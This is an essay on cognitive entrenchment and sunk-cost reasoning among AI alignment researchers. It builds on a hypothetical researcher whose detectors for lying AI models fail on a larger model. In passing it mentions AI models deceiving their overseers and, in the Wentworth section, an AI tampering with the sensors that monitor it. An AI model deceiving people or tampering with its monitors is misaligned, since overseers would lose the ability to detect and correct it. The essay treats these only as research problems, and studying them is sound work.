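# Cognitive entrenchment and sunk investment in a researcher's own agenda

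## What it means to be entrenched in a research agenda

A research agenda is a line of work that a person or group pursues for years, based on one view of a problem and a preferred way of attacking it. People who found or lead an agenda gain skills, colleagues and a reputation from it, but they may also find it harder to see past it or to leave it. Psychologists have two main explanations for this. Cognitive entrenchment concerns what experts stop noticing, and the sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of how much one has already put into it. Both matter for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because its researchers spend years on ideas that nobody can yet fully test.

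In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher has worked for eight years on the idea that people could catch a deceptive AI model by reading its internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes an answer. Her team trains small models to lie about particular facts and builds detectors that pick out the lies. The detectors have improved every year. Then the team tries the newest one on a much larger model, and it catches lies no more often than a colleague who reads only the model's answers. She has funding for two more years and four staff who joined because of her. She could move the team to a different approach to deception or conclude that she has misunderstood the problem, but she decides to refine the detector.

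She is a senior researcher, meaning someone of any age who has founded, led or worked for years within an agenda. A sixty-year-old who changed fields last spring is not senior in this sense. Her proxy task is catching planted lies in small models. A proxy task is a measurable task that researchers use to check progress towards a goal they cannot yet test directly. Whether her decision is a mistake depends on why she made it.

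### Why she might carry on

A researcher's own expertise may keep her from thinking of a better idea. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. People fail to find a better solution because a familiar one has already come to mind. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) write in *Why good thoughts block better ones* that familiar features of the problem trigger the first idea. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with water-jug puzzles, and later researchers extended the finding to expert chess players.

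The proposed mechanism involves schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge that people use to interpret new cases in a domain. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how recognising a situation as familiar activates the schema for dealing with it. The schema then directs attention towards information relevant to it and away from the rest. The person notices mostly information that fits, which seems to confirm that the schema was the right one. Meanwhile, people believe that they are weighing the evidence with an open mind. The researcher in the example has seen detectors fail before, usually because their training data lacked variety, so she examines the training data and never asks whether large models lie in the same way as small ones.

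The same mechanism is useful most of the time. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) give the example of peeling garlic, where someone who has a method that works has no reason to try others on every clove. The definition of Einstellung also requires that a better solution exists. An experimenter who sets a puzzle knows that one does, but in research usually nobody knows, so an observer who accuses a veteran researcher of Einstellung is also claiming to know of a better idea.

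Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a domain. It is broader than Einstellung, which happens on a particular problem, because it describes someone's knowledge across many problems. Stable knowledge is not in itself wrong. Earlier research suggested that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise. Dane proposed that entrenchment also depends on a person's task environment and focus of attention, and that experts can therefore avoid this loss of flexibility. If he is right, the fact that a researcher has spent eight years on one agenda is a poor measure of how entrenched they are.

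She may instead see the alternative clearly but not be able to bring herself to accept the loss of the eight years. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of time, money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, call it irrational by the standard of traditional economic theory, which holds that only future costs and benefits should affect a decision. Past spending is the same whichever option a person picks, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. They attribute the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful, since stopping would mean admitting that the earlier effort went for nothing.

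They also take over an explanation from the economist Richard Thaler, who used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In that theory each additional loss hurts less than the one before it. Thaler's case is a football match in a snowstorm. Write v for the value a person puts on a gain or loss, g for the enjoyment of the match and c for the misery of the snow, and suppose that the two exactly cancel, so that v(g) = −v(−c). Someone with a free ticket is then indifferent about going. Someone who paid a price p for the ticket compares going, worth v(g) + v(−(c + p)), with staying at home, worth v(−p). On top of a loss that already hurts, the snow takes away less than it would alone, and so

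v(g) + v(−(c + p)) > v(−p).

Someone who has already paid for a ticket goes out into the storm to use it. Similarly, two more years on an agenda seem a smaller loss to a researcher who has already spent eight years on it than to someone starting afresh. According to prospect theory, people also especially dislike certain losses. Stopping makes the loss certain, while carrying on leaves some chance of recovering it.

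Observers often call such behaviour escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Arkes and Blumer connect it with Barry Staw's 1976 work on people who felt responsible for the original decision. The term does not specify a cause. A researcher may escalate because of sunk costs, because she has not thought of anything else, or because another two years on the agenda are the best use of her time.

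That last case needs no bias, because she may have weighed the alternatives and found that she would do less good elsewhere. Every change of direction has a switching cost, the time and productivity she would lose by making it. This cost is a sound reason to stay because she has not yet incurred it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) lists expertise, professional networks and reputation as the things established scientists are thought to lose when they move. A pivot is a move to an area or method different from a researcher's previous work, and the pivot penalty is the measured fall in the impact of new work as it moves further from the previous work. Switching costs probably explain only part of the penalty. The same paper reports a comparable penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise or reputation to lose, and suggests that missing training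 in the new field, or a perceived lack of fit with it, also plays a part.

A researcher who has spent eight years on an agenda can easily confuse sunk costs with switching costs, because the same years produce both. The years themselves are a sunk cost, since she can't get them back whatever she does. Leaving behind the skill she gained is a switching cost, and she is right to count it for as long as the skill is useful. How to weigh that skill against the promise of a new direction belongs in the discussion of the case for long commitment.

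Two thought experiments help distinguish the possible explanations for why a researcher stays with her agenda. Suppose a colleague describes a better approach to her in detail. If she had simply failed to see it, she may well take it up. Now suppose someone replaces her who has all her skills and contacts but invested nothing to get them. If the replacement would leave the agenda and she would not, she is staying because of her past investment. If the replacement would also stay, the researcher's reasons concern the future. Nobody can carry out that swap, and real motives mix. Someone who hates the thought of having wasted eight years may come to rate the agenda's prospects more highly and then sincerely give a forward-looking reason for staying, so a researcher's stated reasons are weak evidence of why she stayed.

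### Attempting a radical bet and abandoning one

A radical bet is a research direction that is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did. A researcher who attempts one has to think of it, or recognise it when someone else does, and then keep going through a long stretch in which little works. Abandoning it means noticing that it is failing, accepting the loss and finding something else to do.

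A stable picture of the problem can help a researcher persist with a long-odds project but make it harder for her to know when to drop it. Suppose she began studying the internals of models when that was a radical bet. Most long-odds projects look like failures for years, including the few that eventually succeed, and confidence in her picture kept her going. That confidence now makes it harder for her to tell a slow period from a dead end. The effects may reverse for a bet outside her agenda. Her picture makes her less likely to think of it, but if she tried it for six months, she would have little invested and could drop it easily.

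Past investment has a similar double effect. On the prospect-theory account, someone deep in a loss finds a long shot attractive because they barely feel a further small loss but strongly feel a gain of the same size. A veteran of a struggling agenda might then be more willing than a newcomer to attempt a radical bet, if it offers a chance to rescue the old work. Switching costs discourage her from moving into unfamiliar areas, but do little to discourage a bold project that uses the skills she already has.

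Whether senior researchers are worse placed to attempt a radical bet is a separate empirical question from whether they are worse placed to abandon one. Evidence that experts overlook unfamiliar solutions mainly addresses the first question, while evidence that people keep putting money into failing projects mainly addresses the second. The questions overlap when a researcher must give up the old agenda to attempt a new bet, which is fairly common because few people have time for both.

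### Method, agenda and view of the problem

A researcher can change course at three levels. The woman in the example changes her method if she replaces her detector with one that works on different principles. She changes her agenda if she stops trying to read models and instead has weaker, trusted models monitor the behaviour of stronger ones, though she may still believe that deception by capable models is the main danger. She changes her view of the problem if she concludes that deception was never the main danger, or that no technical fix will arrive in time and that governments must slow AI development.

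A researcher can change methods often while holding everything else fixed. A laboratory that adopts a new technique every six months looks flexible from outside, but it may not have discussed its founding assumption in a decade. Measures of pivoting detect changes of area or method, but they can miss a change of view that leaves the daily work unchanged.

The levels are harder to separate in practice. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical alignment research, which involves designing and running experiments for a given notion of the aim, from conceptual research, which involves trying to improve the notion itself, including how to measure success. He classes benchmark design as conceptual, although in current practice it is closely tied to experimental work and is often the hardest part of it. By that reasoning, if the researcher replaces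 her planted lies with another proxy task, she may be revising her idea of what deception is, even if she calls it an improved test set in her grant report.

Researchers do sometimes change their views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his AI safety job in December 2025, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*. He had come to think that current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Such a large revision changes how urgent every agenda looks, but it isn't enough to decide which one to drop.

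### Why failure is hard to recognise in alignment

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the alignment problem as getting an AI system to do what its user wants. The problem concerns the system's motives, so an aligned system could still be too stupid to succeed. People can check much of this in today's models by watching how the models behave. Aligning systems more capable than their supervisors is harder. Singh points out in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that those supervisors might no longer be able to fully evaluate a system's reasoning or tell when its behaviour departs from what they intended.

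*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful action that nobody intended, and with a sufficiently powerful model they can't safely wait to find out. They must instead study evaluations, internal measurements and weaker models, then judge how much the results imply about the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems doing alignment research, but they say that humans also get these judgements systematically wrong. They list deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing as one of the difficult tasks.

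Other sciences have made such errors and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this kind of correction, because the decisive test might be a catastrophe. They write that at any given moment, most of the field's research could be right or most of it wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which.

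Some researchers dispute that the feedback is so poor. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as arguing that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models, and Garriga-Alonso argues that the field can fail many times and learn from each failure. Both have a point about current systems. But Leike also says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since the models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, took a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), where he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. The dispute is over how far lessons from today's models will apply to later ones, and each new model settles only a little of it.

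Agendas also differ in how much feedback they get. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about evaluating work that researchers can check by experiment or formal methods, and considers conceptual work harder to evaluate. A researcher who predicts how a present-day model will behave can find out within days that she was wrong, while one developing a theory of how a superintelligent system would reason may work for ten years without getting a result that counts clearly against it.

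The researcher with the detector is somewhere between them. Her result is a clear failure of one method on one model. She can plausibly say that larger models need better detectors, and a critic can just as plausibly say that the gap between small and large models was always going to make the agenda fail. Positive results are no easier to interpret. The forum essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* cites the debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some researchers take its success in steering current models as a positive sign, while others see it as a dangerous distraction. The essay concludes that community opinion decides what counts as good work on the central question of superintelligence. That is probably too strong for agendas with real experimental content, but it is close to the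 truth for the choice between agendas.

According to Transformer, about 100 people were working full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 by 2025. With so few people spread across all the approaches to the problem, some agendas will depend on a handful of researchers. In a large field, a stubborn senior researcher does limited harm because other groups are trying other approaches and will eventually prove her wrong. If only five people work on an agenda, her decision to stay or leave may determine whether it continues, and hardly anyone outside the group will know the work well enough to tell her that she is wrong.

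## The case that long commitment impairs judgement

The physicist Max Planck gave the best-known version of the view that long commitment impairs judgement in his *Scientific Autobiography*. He wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because "its opponents eventually die" (in the translation reproduced by Today in Science History) and younger scientists learn it from the start, not because it convinces those opponents. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm, the framework that a whole field shares, have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". In his account, they are more likely to see when the old rules have stopped working because they have had little practice under them.

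Kuhn's wording covers a fifty-year-old chemist who moved into biology last year, so the supposed cause is commitment, not age. If Planck is right about who gives up old ideas and Kuhn is right about who comes up with new ones, senior researchers are worse placed both to abandon a radical bet and to attempt one.

Kuhn also says, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, that committed scientists who meet an anomaly, a result their theory cannot account for, will devise "ad hoc modifications of their theory" to remove the conflict. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2014) attributes to Kuhn the view that established scientists have an incentive to resist a new theory, because accepting it would mean discarding their life's work.

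Planck and Kuhn were generalising from history, and later researchers have tested Planck's remark on working scientists. Kuhn's claim does not account for the proportion of newcomers in a field. If a field doubles in size every ten years, at least half of its members have been in it for less than a decade, and newcomers would found at least half of its new paradigms even if experience made no difference. Showing that commitment is a handicap would require comparing how many paradigms newcomers and veterans found per person.

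### How knowledge becomes entrenched

Dane offers a mechanism for the pattern that Planck and Kuhn thought they saw. According to the summary of the theory in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019), a novice who becomes an expert acquires schemas that are larger, more detailed, more interrelated and more accurate. The schemas then stabilise through use. *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* (Phan and Ngu, 2021) quotes Dane's suggestion that stability comes at least partly from "the frequency with which experts tend to draw on their domain schemas". Someone who relies on the same picture every day, and finds that it works, has little reason to revise it. The links between beliefs probably add to this stability, since changing one belief means changing several others.

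The researcher who builds lie detectors for AI models believes that a model's internal activity contains a readable trace of deception. Her views on how to train a detector, what makes a good test and whom to hire all depend on that belief. She could give up any one of those views fairly easily, but without the belief itself she would have no way to decide what to work on next.

Dane connects the stability of an expert's schemas with three losses. The first is in problem solving, where the expert already has a "best" way to proceed and does not look beyond it, as in the chess experiments on the Einstellung effect. The second is in adaptation, where old knowledge interferes with new. Trinh describes three earlier experiments that introduced new rules to tax students and experienced tax practitioners. The students learned the rules quickly and improved, while the practitioners' performance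 fell because the rules interfered with their reasoning. The third loss is in creative ideas, because an expert who draws on a stable schema tends to produce variations on what it already contains.

According to the theory, the effect is weaker when experts work in a changing task environment, where they keep meeting cases that their schemas do not fit. It is also weaker when they pay attention to matters outside the domain, which gives them other ways of thinking.

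### What the tests have found

Dane's article is purely theoretical. Nine years later, Trinh wrote that no study had tested either condition or measured cognitive entrenchment in organisations.

In her own survey, Trinh asked employees of an American health services organisation to rate their own expertise. They also ranked whether they would rely on feelings, observation, analysis or experiment in eight everyday situations, such as starting something new. Trinh scored people as flexible if their preferences varied from one situation to another. Among the 57 people left in her analysis, each extra point of self-rated expertise on a seven-point scale went with a flexibility score 0.07 lower, a little under half a standard deviation. Colleagues, however, rated the people they considered expert as much more adaptable, although Trinh suspects that raters simply associate the two qualities. The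 survey is a weak test of Dane's theory because nearly everyone in the sample claimed to be an expert (the average was 6.4 out of 7) and the flexibility score doesn't measure how stable a person's knowledge of healthcare is.

Trinh also offers a rival explanation, arguing that experts are under pressure to look confident and consistent, and that they avoid trying new things because a visible mistake would damage their credibility. The founder of an alignment agenda might then defend it in public long after she had privately begun to doubt it. Trinh's results here were also mixed. People who rated themselves as more expert generally rated themselves as more adaptable too. They also had a stronger wish to perform well, which was linked to slightly lower self-rated adaptability but to higher ratings of adaptability from colleagues.

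Larger studies bear on the two conditions indirectly. For attention outside the domain, the most relevant is by Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, who analysed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They measured how the number of fields a scientist has worked in, F, grows with the number of papers N, using the relation

F ∼ N^β.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, meaning that the number of fields he worked in grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, it grew by about 17%. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, those in the top quarter for β were more likely throughout their careers to write highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later authors cite in place of earlier work. Late in their careers, they wrote such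 papers about as often as specialists did early in theirs. They were also less likely to keep citing the literature of their early years most heavily, which is roughly what we would expect if their schemas were less stable. But they published fewer papers, and their disruptiveness still declined with age. Lin and colleagues did not assign anyone to change fields, so people who move a lot may have been flexible to begin with.

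The fall of the Soviet Union created a natural experiment on the pace of change, because it brought Soviet mathematicians' work to colleagues elsewhere and accelerated some areas of mathematics more than others. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, found that generalists did best where change was slow and that specialists gained an advantage as it sped up. This fits Dane's first condition if rapid change keeps specialists from becoming entrenched. Specialists may also have gained because they could understand the new results sooner, which would not require their schemas to loosen.

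### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth makes a similar charge against alignment researchers in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a forum post subtitled as a postmortem. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. By "streetlighting" he means working on problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He assumes that most of the field does this, refers doubters to other essays, and uses the post to explain why it happens.

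Part of Wentworth's answer is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the better answer. After a few months Alice correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob has some modest results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across a whole field, most of those who remain after eight years will be people whose problems gave them something to show. An observer who saw senior researchers crowded onto tractable agendas might well blame entrenchment, even if nobody's judgement had deteriorated. Wentworth concedes that, in this model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

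The rest of Wentworth's answer is what he calls flinching away. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, leaving them unable to detect the failure or learn from it. She wonders whether one could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by assuming the difficulty away, or by saying that partial progress is still useful or that her work is for near-term systems that will solve the harder problems themselves. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful. Wentworth writes that someone in her position "will always be able to find some rationalization", and that if you argue her out of one she will soon have another.

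But Carol has only just arrived, so her reaction, which takes a few seconds, cannot be the result of a long career. Wentworth's post gives much more reason to distrust researchers' justifications for their work than to think that long commitment makes those justifications worse. One could argue that years in an agenda give people practised answers and colleagues who repeat them, but Wentworth does not. He proposes recruiting people similar to Kuhn's newcomers, with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

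In the comments, someone with friends at several safety organisations said that around 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. The commenter argued that if those researchers were so badly mistaken, Wentworth should be able to convince them, and was fairly sure that he could not. The commenter accepted that people might resist arguments against their own research, but thought it would be surprising if they also resisted valid arguments against every other useless kind of research, where they had nothing to protect.

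One reply was that flinching distorts beliefs that many agendas depend on. A person attached to the idea of keeping an AI system in a sealed environment may protect that idea by denying that AI could become vastly more capable than humans. That denial also hides the flaws in other plans, such as releasing a system in stages and recalling it if it misbehaves. Another participant had found that people rarely deny the problem when someone explains it to them. Instead, they fall back on saying that their work is one part of a larger solution, or a step towards something better. They will not give up the belief that "my research is high value".

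On the first account, argument achieves almost nothing, while on the second it can move a researcher from a large claim to a smaller one. The second account is more useful because it predicts a specific change that an observer could look for. The person who defended the first account also agreed that the field would probably solve alignment eventually by working outwards from tractable problems, but thought this would take far too long. So part of the disagreement is about how much time is left, and someone can be wrong about that without avoiding anything difficult.

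Later reviews of the post split in the same way. A critical review says that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that most of the post is a complaint that other researchers' taste differs from his. A favourable review praises the post's account of flinching but argues that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem.

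### Entrenchment or honest disagreement

Wentworth has a long-held agenda of his own, and Bob could make the same accusation against him, since a theorist with few visible results can always say that the real problem is hard. Having a justification ready proves very little in either case, because people with good reasons have one too.

The ways scientists set aside unwelcome data are similarly ambiguous. LITFL's *Cognitive Rigidity*, a page on a medical education site, lists six from Chinn and Brewer (1993): ignoring the data, finding fault with them, saying they do not apply, putting off considering them, reinterpreting them, and making a minor change to the theory. Each of these is sometimes correct, as when a physicist saves time by ignoring a report of a perpetual motion machine.

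Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether someone is entrenched. Phan and Ngu discuss José Mourinho, a football manager who won more than 25 titles. After his results declined, a commentator diagnosed cognitive entrenchment. His attachment to the same methods would have looked like conviction when he was winning.

A better test looks at how someone's confidence changes as results come in. Let H be the assumption on which an agenda rests and E a new result. Then

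odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

Suppose the researcher with the lie detector gives odds of 4 to 1 that large models lie much as small ones do, while her critic gives 1 to 4. Before the next experiment, they agree that a failure would be three times as likely if she is wrong. The detector fails. Her odds should fall to 4 to 3 and his to 1 to 12. They still disagree, and both are being reasonable. After three such failures, if the experiments are independent, her odds should be 4 to 27, or about 13 per cent. If she is still at her original 80 per cent, she must have judged each failure just as likely on her view as on his. She might be right to do that once, since detectors do have bugs. If she does it three times, each time for a new reason she had not mentioned beforehand, she is probably entrenched.

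The critic has to accept the same terms. If he believes that good behaviour in today's models is no evidence about later ones, he should say which model's good behaviour would count as evidence, and how much it would change his mind. This test doesn't work for agendas that produce no clear results for ten years. The charge of entrenchment is almost impossible to rebut in those cases, and that is a reason to make it less often.

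The commenter's point about other people's research suggests another way to tell sunk investment from entrenchment. A researcher who is protecting her past investment should judge her own agenda more leniently than a rival one with the same record of failures. If her schema is at fault, she should make the same mistake about any project that shares its assumptions, even one she has no stake in. Someone could test for this difference by showing researchers matched results with the agendas' names removed.

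### What the theory predicts for alignment since 2023

Since 2023, developers have replaced their leading AI models every few months, which seems to be the kind of changing environment that Dane says prevents entrenchment. Researchers who experiment on current models should therefore be less entrenched than equally senior theorists, whose subject does not change with each new release.

Machine learning went through a comparable upheaval after 2012, when deep neural networks displaced older statistical methods. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in the decade before. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100, and compared different years of the same careers. Before the shift, the score had no clear relation to how often the papers were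 cited. Afterwards, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with roughly 0.3 more papers a year. Researchers who had been successful before the shift adapted more slowly.

The field's most successful members had formed their schemas in a calmer period, and a sudden shock differs from years of steady change, so the fact that they kept to their old work as the field changed quickly may not count against Dane. Bao and colleagues also cannot tell whether these people failed to see the value of deep learning or saw it and continued their old work anyway. They point out that sticking to familiar work can be a rational response to institutions that reward steady output.

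The theory is also hard to apply to an alignment researcher who uses one framework on a new model every three months, because frequent use stabilises a schema while a changing environment loosens it. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether the new models ever make the framework fail. New models often make a method fail, so these researchers can be expected to change methods readily. New models much less often contradict a belief about how a superintelligent system would behave, and each one that a researcher can interpret in the old terms may make her surer of that belief. On this reading, the years since 2023 have made experimental researchers more flexible about their tools and perhaps their proxy tasks, but have done little to make them less fixed in their view of the problem.

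One could check this by comparing how often experimental researchers and theorists of equal seniority change agenda per clear failure. Counting changes per year would mislead, because theorists meet fewer clear failures. If experimental researchers were just as slow to change agenda, rapid change in the models would not be protecting them in the way Dane's theory suggests.

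## The case that long commitment is reasonable

A researcher who is slow to change agenda may be making the right choice. Retraining takes time that she may not have, and a field can gain from having a few people who carry on after everyone else has stopped. These two arguments can conflict, because a decision that lowers one researcher's chances of success may still raise the field's.

### Whether one researcher should switch

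Suppose that each further year on lie detectors gives the researcher a 1.0-point chance of success, or 1 in 100. A different agenda would give her 1.4 points a year, but only after a year of retraining in which she achieves nothing. These numbers are only illustrative. Write a for her yearly chance if she stays, b for her yearly chance once she has switched, r for the years of retraining and T for the years she has left. Chances this small roughly add up from year to year, so staying is worth aT and switching is worth b(T − r). Switching is better when

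b(T − r) > aT, or equivalently T > br/(b − a).

Here the break-even point is 1.4/0.4, or 3.5 years. With ten years left she should switch, since that gives her 12.6 points against 10 for staying. With three years left she should stay, since switching gives her 2.8 points against 3.0. T, the number of years she has left, can be shorter than the time until she retires. If she is thirty but expects the AI systems that worry her to arrive in three years, T is three.

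Now suppose she overrates her own agenda by 30 per cent. She thinks it gives her 1.0 point a year, but it gives her 0.77. The true break-even point is then 1.4/0.63, or 2.2 years. With three years left, she stays because she expects 3.0 points, more than the 2.8 she would get by switching, but staying will give her only 2.3.

The bias misleads her only if she has between 2.2 and 3.5 years left. With ten years she would switch despite the bias, and with two she would be right to stay. The range grows as the alternative gets less attractive. If the alternative offered 1.2 points a year, the same bias would mislead her anywhere between 2.8 and 6 years. If she overrated her agenda enough that it seemed to offer 1.4 points a year, she would never switch, however long she had.

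She can also make the opposite mistake. A new agenda tends to look better than it is, because nobody has yet spent years finding its faults. If its true rate is 1.1 points a year rather than the 1.4 she expects, the break-even point is 11 years, and a researcher with six years left would get 5.5 points by moving and 6.0 by staying. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a computer program that overestimates new projects and always picks the option it rates highest. It never commits the sunk cost fallacy but never finishes anything either. Some reluctance to leave old work would help a person with that habit, although the two errors would cancel only by luck.

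Her eight past years affect the formula only through a and r. A newcomer to lie detection might manage only 0.5 points a year, and the rest of her 1.0 comes from the skill she has built up. If half of what she knows carries over, she might retrain in six months, which would lower the break-even point to 1.75 years. Setting a at 1.0 because she is good at the work, then adding a bonus to avoid wasting the years that made her good at it, would count those years twice. The pivot penalty measured among working scientists gives a rough idea of how much moving can set a researcher back.

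*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts how biologists separated past investment from future need. Robert Trivers's analysis implied that parents short of resources would favour the older of two offspring because they had invested more in it. Dawkins and Carlisle pointed out in 1976 that the older one also needs less further care, which is reason enough to favour it. For the same reason, an agenda two years from a usable result deserves preference over one ten years away, however much work has gone into either.

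### What past effort says about the future

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can rationally take sunk costs into account because of the information they carry, reputation, and limits on time and money. The calculation above already includes the limit on time, since someone with few years left has less time to make up for what they lose by moving.

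Their argument about information depends on the hazard rate, the chance that a project will succeed in the next period given that it has not succeeded yet. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an earlier version in which they point out that past investment is irrelevant only when this rate is exactly constant. Past investment is a reason to continue if the rate rises as work goes on, and a reason to stop if it falls. They add that, other things equal, a greater investment usually means that success is closer.

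That is a fair assumption about a tunnel. It is a poor one about a research agenda that may rest on a false idea. Suppose that an agenda has a 1 in 10 chance of being workable at all and that, if it is, it has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding each year. In its first year the chance of success is 1 point, as in the example. After t years without success, the chance that it is workable is

0.1 × 0.9^t / (0.1 × 0.9^t + 0.9).

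This comes to 7.5 per cent after three years and 4.6 per cent after eight, so the yearly chance of success falls from 1.0 per cent to 0.75 per cent and then to 0.46 per cent. A researcher who ignored her first three years without success would overrate her agenda by a third, slightly more than in the example. She could make that mistake even if she didn't care at all about wasted effort.

Greater skill has the opposite effect. If eight years of practice had doubled her yearly chance of success within a workable agenda, to 1 in 5, her overall chance would be back up to 0.91 points. So long experience can justify staying on an agenda that a newcomer should avoid, but only if it has made her that much better at it. Her skill at building detectors also won't help if large models do not lie in the way she thinks they do.

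*Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* gives another informational reason to respect past investment. The amount someone spent on a project is a sign of how highly they valued it at the time, perhaps after more thought or with better evidence than they have now. A researcher who carefully compared six agendas before choosing one may have forgotten why she rejected the other five, and she would be wise to find out before switching to one of them. But she made that judgement without the eight years of results, so she should give it less weight as the results come in.

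### Defences of honouring sunk costs

Some philosophers go further and defend giving weight to the past for its own sake. Thomas Kelly did so in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes one of his examples. If people have made sacrifices for a valuable goal that they can no longer reach themselves, someone else can keep those sacrifices from having been in vain by finishing the project. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts.

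The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, found Kelly's idea interesting but thought it needed a fuller theory of which past actions deserve redemption. His example was the Boston Red Sox, a baseball team that kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Continuing to play him while he hit badly did nothing to redeem the decision to hire him.

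Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, argues that a past investment is sunk only if nothing a person can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. Money spent on a concert ticket is sunk even if the buyer uses the ticket. Kauppinen contrasts this with a biologist who has led a successful nine-year campaign against a company's genetically modified cattle feed. The company then offers her a laboratory, and her campaign will collapse if she accepts. She can therefore still ruin the value of those nine years, and she has a reason of her own not to. Kauppinen agrees with the economists that honouring a sunk cost is irrational, but denies that every past investment is sunk.

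This defence applies only weakly to research. If the lie detectors one day form part of a working safeguard, the researcher's eight years will have contributed to something valuable, and she may reasonably want that. But if she spends two more years on the agenda and it fails, she will have redeemed nothing and will have ten years to regret instead of eight. The benefit of redeeming her past work is also mostly hers, because a safeguard protects everyone else equally well whether or not it uses that work. Her wish to redeem it could be a reason to choose between two equally promising agendas, but it could not justify choosing the one less likely to prevent a catastrophe.

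Long commitment also tempts people to change their goals. Marginal Revolution mentions Gilbert Harman's observation that people adopt new goals chosen so that their past efforts count as a means to them. For example, a researcher who can no longer claim that her detectors will catch a dangerous model may decide that her goal is to audit small models.

There is a more modest reason to stay when neither option is clearly better. IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) reports that Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie defend sticking with a past decision when a person's preferences are incomplete, because it creates stability. Two agendas in alignment are often hard to rank, and a researcher who reconsidered her choice every spring would lose a year to retraining each time she switched. This reason no longer applies once she can rank the agendas.

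Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, defends honouring sunk costs by appealing to reputation. He compares two people who each lose $100 and end up with an opera ticket. One bought the ticket and no longer feels like going. The other got it from a clerk who mistook it for a $100 bill. Doody thinks only the buyer feels pressure to go, so the lost money cannot explain the pressure. He argues that going lets the buyer hide what he calls diachronic misfortune, which means having acted over time in a way that left you worse off, by your own lights, than you could have been. Other people want teammates whose plans work out, but they can rarely see how good a decision was when someone made it, so they judge it by the result. Doody argues that social creatures have therefore come to care about telling a flattering story of their own past, and that acting on this desire need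 not be irrational.

He also considers the objection that such a person is not really honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, everyone who had bought one would sensibly go to the opera, but they would go to avoid the explosion, not because they had paid for the ticket.

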